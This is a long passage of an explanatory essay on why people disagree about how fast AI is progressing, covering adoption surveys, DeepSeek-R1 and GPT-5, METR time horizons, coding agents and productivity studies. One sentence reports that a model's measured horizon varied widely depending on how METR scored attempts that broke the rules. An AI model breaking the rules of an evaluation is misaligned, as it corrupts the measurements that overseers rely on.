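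Narayanan and Kapoor are also unimpressed by a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix. They object that the other services had obstacles to early growth. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify was at first open only to people with an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but was "something of a dud" afterwards. They also pointed out that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply within a year, though that argument is much weaker now that ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users.

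The share of people using AI and the share of work hours spent using it have both risen since. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use among Americans at 62% in May 2026. *AI Use in the Real World* finds that US workers use AI for about 5.2% of their work hours, or two hours a week, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands. The share of users is now about 1.5 times what it was in the earlier survey, and the share of hours is between about 1.5 and 10 times what it was. The surveys differ in their questions and samples, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that newer users make only light use of AI.

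Google's ATLAS data from 2026 show that AI use is broad but shallow. People's conversations with AI touch on activities that fill 98% of Americans' waking hours. But in the median occupation with any AI use, people use it for only 21% of tasks. They use it for more than three-quarters of tasks in 3% of occupations, including software testers and human resources specialists.

So each side is right about its own statistic. People tried generative AI unusually fast, but it still occupies a small part of the working week. Hours of use show how far work has changed better than the number of people who have tried AI does, but they are becoming less reliable because someone who spends five minutes assigning an agent a day's work may report only five minutes of use. Time spent also falls when a tool gets faster.

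Narayanan and Kapoor have a good explanation of why AI's spread feels faster than the hours of use suggest. In the 1990s, people could go years without having to decide whether to use the internet, because computers were expensive. Anyone who hears of a new use for AI can try it that afternoon, so they have to decide whether to. Most of the time they decide not to, but they have still had to think about AI again. The two researchers first attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias, but they now say they were wrong.

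*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the argument for AI as normal technology remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be the case for some readers, but it has no bearing on how many hours people use AI.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some advances matter before anyone adopts them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Such cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, and a weakness makes one of them easier to solve. The companies said that these weaknesses had always existed and were no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, do not share them.

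Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography sooner (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

This advance has almost no users or hours of use. The public cannot use the models, and the companies are keeping their methods secret. Yet it has already changed a government agency's instructions to its networks.

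Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the case follows their pattern. The harm would come only when someone used such an attack, and defending against it means slowly upgrading systems one at a time. But adoption is measured by counting users, which is a better measure of benefits than of harm from attacks. A translation tool with one user helps one person, while one competent team with a method for breaking widely used encryption could harm millions. Their principle that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, is therefore not very reassuring if use by a single team counts as deployment.

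The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that many readers find the framework useful for economics but remain unconvinced about safety. It favours resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, over attempts to keep a dangerous capability in a few hands. Such attempts fail as soon as one other group acquires the capability. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying both approaches. They have restricted access to the findings, but they also warn that American laboratories are not the only ones, which is a good reason to replace the encryption quickly.

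### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November 2026, when the three launched STABL, a non-profit research organisation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. The three place many heads of AI companies high on the first axis and low on the second, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who also expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They place people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed, and want technology to fit around them, low on the first and high on the second. They put themselves high on both.

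Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and their opponents answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the opponents are right about the trials but should also ask how to make testing faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor now say plainly that AI is transformative and that they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because they had already compared AI to electricity in the second sentence of their 2025 essay. Their views have changed more on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they barely discussed it and thought the field was nowhere close, although they admitted in a footnote to their guide that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By November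 2026, measuring progress towards it was the first item on their research agenda. They still expect the pace of AI's impact to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

All three study AI professionally and understand language models well enough to test the leading ones. Their technical knowledge has not led them to accept the forecasts common at the laboratories or to consider AI overrated. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their position could be considered sceptical only "in the Silicon Valley bubble", and that their expectations for AI's effect on labour are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. They also have a stake in this framework, since they are building a book and now an organisation on it.

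They still have doubts about capability because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is direct evidence about open-ended research, but it covers only the agents tested, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

Ten days after they published this, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The result fits their expectation of rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof. It fits less well with their 2025 view that there are relatively few real-world intellectual tasks at which AI would far outdo people, as it does in chess.

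## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 in 2025: surprise measured against different baselines

Narayanan and Kapoor judge an advance by what it changes over years. Most people judge a new model in its first week by comparing it with an earlier one, but they don't all choose the same one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 amazed the public and frightened investors, while some specialists said it was roughly what they had expected. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and specialists again said the model was close to the existing trend.

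### DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, according to The Edge Singapore. That was the biggest one-day loss in US stock-market history and more than twice the previous record, Nvidia's own loss of about $279 billion. Li_Dan (2025) reported in *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value* that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on the App Store.

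Investors were reacting mostly to the reported cost of training. DeepSeek said it had spent about $5.58 million training V3, the model R1 was built on, while American companies were planning to spend billions on chips. If a rival could match their models for so little, Nvidia might sell far fewer chips.

The $5.58 million covered less than many people assumed. DeepSeek multiplied the roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time needed for V3's final training run by a rental price of $2 an hour. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America analysts called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. DeepSeek had disclosed these omissions in its own technical report. The figure also left out the second stage of training, which turned V3 into R1, though DeepSeek later put the cost of that stage at only $294,000.

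### Amodei's calculation

Two days after the crash, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He worked out how much cheaper V3 should have been than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet if DeepSeek had merely kept up with the usual fall in costs.

1. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. Over nine months the fall would be 4^0.75, or about 2.8, and over a full year it would be 4. He therefore expected an equally good model to cost a third or a quarter as much.
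2. V3 was not equally good. Amodei put the difference at a factor of 2, meaning that even when Anthropic trained Sonnet, a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much.
3. Multiplying the two gives 4 × 2 = 8. By his reckoning, a V3 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would have been "totally normal".

Amodei said only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 was about 5.4 times cheaper. That is a smaller reduction than expected from the trend, which is why he described DeepSeek as on trend at best.

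The result depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate the expected ratio is 1.68 × 2, or about 3.4, and a V3 that was 5.4 times cheaper would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei chose a higher rate because the 2020 estimate ignored improvements in hardware and researchers had probably sped up since. He also pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price to customers. The price therefore fell more than sixfold a year, although prices also depend on competition and profit margins.

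Amodei had a stake in the answer, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend American limits on selling chips to China. Outsiders also cannot check what Sonnet cost. But the comparison that frightened investors, between $6 million and billions, was clearly wrong, because it compared the cost of one training run with other companies' entire budgets. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei thought its total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's.

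He also thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion about Nvidia, and called the fall in its shares "baffling". He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend as much as before, or more, on a better model instead of buying fewer chips to make the same one.

### Which specialists R1 surprised

According to Amodei, people should have taken notice a month earlier, when DeepSeek released V3. He admired its engineering, including its use of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he again credited DeepSeek with "some important innovations". He found R1 much less interesting because it added the kind of training with checkable rewards that OpenAI had used for its o1 model, available in preview since September 2024.

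Anyone at a leading laboratory already knew about o1, released in September 2024, and V3, released that December, but most of the public had missed both. V3 attracted little attention outside the field, and o1 was for paying customers, so for many people R1 was the first model they had used that reasoned at length. R1 also displayed its reasoning, which o1 kept hidden. Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons R1 drew so much attention, and he noted that showing the reasoning was an interface choice unrelated to the model itself. ChatGPT's chat page had similarly drawn attention to GPT-3.5.

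Other specialists thought R1 mattered a great deal. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run, modify and study it. It had also published its training recipe, whereas OpenAI had revealed little about how it made o1. R1-Zero, an experimental model described in DeepSeek's paper, attracted particular interest. The researchers made it by training the pretrained V3 directly with checkable rewards, skipping the usual step of showing it worked examples. Its score on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began writing longer chains of reasoning without having seen any to copy. The team behind the ARC benchmark of visual puzzles considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1.

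Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic may have learned little from this, since they already had similar methods, but university researchers could now study such training in a leading model for the first time. Specialists disagreed about R1 partly because they too had different baselines. Amodei compared it with what his company already knew how to do, while academics compared it with published research.

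### How users received GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users complained that its answers were shorter and colder than those of GPT-4o, the model they were used to, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Paying customers objected to tighter limits on how many questions they could ask. GPT-5 was several models, with a program that decided which questions needed slow reasoning. That program broke on the first day, so users got weaker answers than they should have.

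Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman conceded that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

Altman had also raised expectations by comparing GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. Some specialists were disappointed too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that much more training with checkable rewards could drive very fast progress that year. If so, models might by August have been completing programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Instead, he saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

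Epoch AI compared benchmark scores across GPT generations and concluded that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

### METR's time horizon

Greenblatt's eight hours refers to a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the measure "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

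METR has a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, that a program can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to do them and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

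GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. Although the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, GPT-5's results varied from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also warns that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

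To say whether a model is on trend, one needs a rate of growth. On its original tasks METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The expected horizon after some number of days is therefore

later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(days / 196)

OpenAI's previous leading model, o3, had a horizon of 94 minutes and came out 113 days before GPT-5. The formula gives 94 × 2^(113/196), or about 140 minutes, three more than METR measured for GPT-5.

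That close agreement is partly luck. Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, and at that rate GPT-5 should have reached 168 minutes. METR's margin of error ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so its measurement easily fits both rates. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggested that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, METR measured 2 hours and 42 minutes and called that on trend as well. The data do show that progress had not stopped, at least on these tasks.

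### Why frequent releases look small

METR (2026) later remeasured several models on a larger set of tasks. The last two columns below compare each model's new horizon with that of the model above it and with GPT-4's.

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | Compared with the model above | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 17 times | 17 times |
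| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 2 times | 35 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 1.8 times | 61 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 1.5 times | 91 times |

A programmer who tried every new model in 2025 never saw the horizon much more than double from one model to the next. GPT-5 would have seemed to her a useful improvement on o3, and she might well have wondered why others were so impressed. Someone who had last tried GPT-4 in 2023 would have seen a 61-fold increase all at once. By the surprise formula, the programmer would have experienced the same increase as a series of smaller surprises.

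This explains why specialists were unimpressed by R1 when the public was amazed, but it does not explain the complaints about GPT-5. GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks was about five minutes, so the jump to GPT-5 was almost as large for its users as for people who had last used GPT-4. If baselines were all that mattered, GPT-4o's users should have been delighted.

They probably weren't, for two reasons. Many of them never used the model that METR tested, because ChatGPT answered most everyday questions with GPT-5's faster version, which did little reasoning. They had also used GPT-4o for conversation and advice, not three-hour programming tasks, so they were comparing GPT-5 with a chatbot companion whose manner they liked. A baseline depends on the task as well as the earlier model, and these users judged GPT-5 on different tasks from METR's.

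### Problems with reading the trend line

METR's chart could miss what GPT-4o's users cared about because none of its tasks involve being good company. It could also miss what programmers care about. When METR ran a model on a small set of real software tasks, the model's code often passed automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. A developer who complains that the latest model writes unusable code may therefore be right even if the trend line is accurate.

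The trend also changes when the tasks change. When METR used a larger task set, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from just under 140 minutes to 214, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the others. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because an error as large as the ordinary difference in speed between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. So METR's chart is better evidence about the rate of progress than about the length of task a given model can do.

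A more awkward problem is that a good part of the 61-fold increase a returning user would have seen came in a range that models get through quickly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is near the bottom of the easier range.

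Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one point always means the same improvement, the way one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Benchmarks may show that one model is better than another, but they cannot show whether GPT-5 was a big leap or a small increment. If Lewis is right, the enthusiast and the disappointed user cannot settle their argument with any existing chart. They can still settle narrower questions, such as whether GPT-5 completes a particular task that o3 could not.

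Extrapolating is risky even for people who know the data well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. A little under two doublings a year would bring the leading model to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she guessed 24 because recent progress looked faster. Within weeks METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

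She also stressed that the 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 196 days, Opus 4.6 should have reached about six and a half hours, which is inside that range. The comparison with the trend also depends on the success rate. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Opus 4.6 is slightly above the trend for tasks that a model completes half the time, and on the trend or slightly off it at a success rate of 80%.

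### Costs and time horizons by late 2026

If Amodei's fourfold rate held for the two years after V3, the cost of training an equally good model has fallen 16-fold, from $5.58 million to about $350,000. Time horizons have grown faster than the long-term trend. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is about 11 times GPT-5's 214 minutes, though METR changed its tasks again between the two estimates. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

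Such models have become difficult to measure. In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts that broke the rules. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that work inside AI companies looks nothing like METR's chart. Extrapolating METR's measure to 1 September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's records of its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon implied by Google's (about 9 minutes).

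The gap is probably too large for exaggerated benchmarks alone to explain. Some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or an unworkable idea. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks are like that, no model can reach 80% success at any length. Naam has had to answer critics who raised the problem of impossible tasks. But a manager deciding what to delegate also has to deal with missing files and bad ideas, so the company records may be the better guide for her.

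METR has tried to bring its own tests closer to such work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that required judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

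## Coding agents in 2026: who sees the strongest models at work

In its 2026 tests, METR found models that were improving quickly at some tasks but were still poor at those that needed judgement. What people think of AI may therefore depend on which model they use and what they ask it to do. Andrej Karpathy, the former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, made the clearest case for this in an April 2026 post on X. Axios quoted his remark there about a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability".

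### Karpathy's two groups

Karpathy was replying to someone who had written that people's awe at AI is perfectly correlated with how much they use it to code. He described two groups talking past each other.

People in the first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the past year and let it shape their view. They laughed at its mistakes. In one viral video, its voice mode mishandled the question of whether to drive or walk to a car wash, where the car would be needed. People in the second group paid for the best agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. These agents can edit files, run a program, read the error message and try again. Karpathy wrote that the agents now solved programming problems that would normally take days or weeks.

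Both groups were right about what they had seen. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than the best one ChatGPT offers. When he asked it when its knowledge ended, it answered April 2024. He thought many people would not realise the voice model was weaker, because they would expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to.

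Karpathy's explanation depends on what people use a model for as well as whether they pay for a better one. Someone who spends $200 a month and asks for help with emails will still see little of the recent progress, because most of it has been in technical work.

Karpathy also passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that became a craze in February 2026, may have caused such a stir because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents. If so, people need access more than expertise to be impressed. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) reports that so many people bought Mac Minis, which are small computers, to run such assistants that they started to sell out around Silicon Valley, but buyers there are hardly typical of the public.

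### Why technical work improved most

Karpathy gave two reasons for this uneven capability. One is training with checkable rewards, which he called the major new training stage of 2025 in a review that Willison (2025) quotes. He had described the method's main weakness that October in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If only three of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, training makes every token in those three more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields only one piece of information, whether the answer was right. The method therefore needs a great many attempts. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that for a task to suit the method, the model must be able to start again from the same point,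 make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward automatically.

Programming meets all three conditions because a computer can restore the original code, run many attempts at once and test the results. A lawyer's negotiation meets none, because nobody can rerun it against the same opponent, it may take weeks, and the two sides may disagree about whether it went well.

The model must also succeed occasionally. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

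1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent succeeds at a task 3% of the time, a hundred attempts will include a success about 95% of the time. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, they will include one only about 1% of the time, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. Karpathy ran into this problem in his early years at OpenAI, when he worked on agents that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard and found rewards too rarely to learn. Today's agents start from a pretrained language model, which already succeeds at some tasks, and each improvement lets them succeed at harder tasks often enough to learn from them.

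Karpathy's other reason is that businesses pay well for programming tools, so AI companies put the largest share of their staff on improving them. According to Willison, OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using checkable rewards to improve their models' code.

Code that passes a test can still be poor, however. In January 2026 Karpathy complained that agents would write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he asked. A test that only checks whether a program works does not reward a model for keeping it short.

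### How Karpathy changed his mind

Karpathy was unimpressed with agents in October 2025, when he told Patel that they "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. He also said "it's slop" of the models that he thought the industry was pretending were amazing.

Andrej Karpathy had just spent more than a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that show every step of building a small ChatGPT. Coding agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for coordinating eight graphics chips during training, but the models kept suggesting the standard one. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the interview shook the technology world. One chief executive wrote that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

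In November Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions reversed, according to his post covered in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). Axios reported in April that he was spending 16 hours a day giving instructions to groups of agents.

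Karpathy understood language models equally well in October and December, and he had access to the best public models in both months. But in November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models. Other programmers changed their minds at about the same time, including Max Woolf, a sceptic. Willison (2026) recommends Woolf's detailed account of trying the new agents.

Some of the change may have come from the work Karpathy was doing and the standard he applied. Nanochat's code was unlike most of what the models had learned from. In October he was comparing agents with an employee or an intern, a stricter definition than the one preferred by Willison (2025), who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents. By Karpathy's standard, agents still had serious faults in January. They made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking and did not ask for clarification, and he advised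 people to "watch them like a hawk".

His reversal looks much more abrupt than the trend in METR's time horizons. A simple calculation shows how gradual progress can feel like a sudden change. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the task herself. With a success rate of p, her average time in minutes is

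30 + 60 × (1 − p)

If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, she spends 66 minutes, which is longer than she would take without it. At 70% she spends 48 minutes, and she will probably start using it for everything. The break-even point is a 50% success rate, so a modest improvement can be enough to make an agent save time.

### Matt Shumer's essay

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published an essay on X about the programmers' experience, written for the people in his life who did not work in AI. *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) reports that the essay had 73 million views within two days by X's own count, which is not always reliable.

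Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed everyone's life. He wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He would describe an app, leave for four hours and return to find that an agent had written it, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. He said that people who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 were right at the time, but that the free version was now over a year behind the paid ones. He compared judging AI by the free version to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He concluded that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term.

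Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed with Matt Shumer that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that the evidence was almost entirely personal. He also rejected the comparison with Covid because a virus, unlike AI adoption, does not have to wait for regulators or company purchasing departments.

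Shumer's argument is weakest where he extends it from programming to every other job. He wrote that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously", but if Karpathy is right about training, it improves much faster at work that a computer can check. Shumer's evidence about law was that the managing partner of a large firm used AI for hours a day and found it kept improving. That shows the tools are useful to one lawyer, but it doesn't show that they can replace him.

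Shumer also said the apps his agents built were "usually perfect", weeks after Karpathy had compared agents' mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer. Both may have been reporting honestly. Ordinary apps resemble thousands of others on the web, and a person who tests an app by using it won't notice the faults in its code. Shumer had a commercial interest in enthusiasm about AI, but he suggested a fair test, which was to pay $20 for a month of the best model and spend an hour a day trying it on real work.

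### What laboratory staff see first

By September the two experiences differed even more. VandeHei and Allen described AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". They contrasted a mid-career manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to improve her emails, with an Anthropic employee, who watches models improve all day. He spends his evenings and weekends discussing them with equally absorbed people, which could strengthen his convictions whether or not they are true.

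Laboratory staff work with models weeks before release and see early data on future models months ahead, which no subscription offers. This access can matter a great deal, as when Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find cryptographic weaknesses. Because outsiders lack the same access, they have difficulty checking the staff's warnings, and VandeHei and Allen note that critics hear those warnings as fear-based marketing.

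A head start of weeks or months is too short to explain much of a disagreement that has lasted for years. People who last tried a chatbot in 2024 are further behind the current public models than those models are behind the laboratories' internal ones.

### Whether heavy users know how much AI helps them

Heavy users have seen more of AI than anyone else, but they may still misjudge it. In a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers, although Platformer suspected that some of this was an illusion. METR had already tested a similar belief in a randomised trial.

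*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI for the easier tasks and credited it with their speed.

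The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

Machine-learning experts' predictions were even less accurate. Fifty-four of them, from universities and leading laboratories, predicted on average that AI would cut the time by 38%, while 34 economics experts predicted 39%. Knowing how the models work gave the machine-learning experts no useful advantage in predicting how much the models would help.

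The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and reviewing. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time, though the evidence for that explanation was mixed.

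The slowdown occurred in an unusual setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that an assistant had little to add. The researchers thought AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects. The margin of error for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Models have improved greatly since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed.

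METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

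METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter. A researcher might spend minutes building an interactive display of her data that would once have taken days, yet learn nothing new from it.

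People who used AI more reported larger gains in value, while METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to its staff knowing about the earlier trial and correcting their answers. It also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold. Two had published work it could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

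### From writing code to releasing software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, avoided the problem of self-assessment by measuring what programmers produced. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the year of adoption might have been using it privately.

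The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposed set of changes for colleagues to review and add to a project, and a release is a numbered version for users.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
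| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. This measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all.

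To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that code (x) and human review (h) both start at 1 and matter equally. The standard formula then gives

output = (½ × x^−3 + ½ × h^−3)^(−1/3)

If x rises to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises to only about 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it above 1.26, because unreviewed code would pile up. The actual model has several such stages, but the principle is the same. A programmer whose commits have nearly tripled because of AI would therefore be wrong to expect nearly three times as much finished software.

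The researchers then looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. Willison, for example, had an agent build a version of the programming language JavaScript that ran inside another language, Python, over the winter holidays. He later admitted that nobody needed a "buggy, slow, insecure half-baked" version of JavaScript, and he has quietly retired many of his other projects from that period.

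These figures miss some of AI's value because they leave out most software that companies write for their own use. A program that one person writes to use for a single afternoon may also never be released. Karpathy praised Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 for making such single-use apps. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, which could bias the comparison, though the researchers found no sign that adopters had already been pulling ahead of the developers they were matched with.

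### What people can infer from their own use

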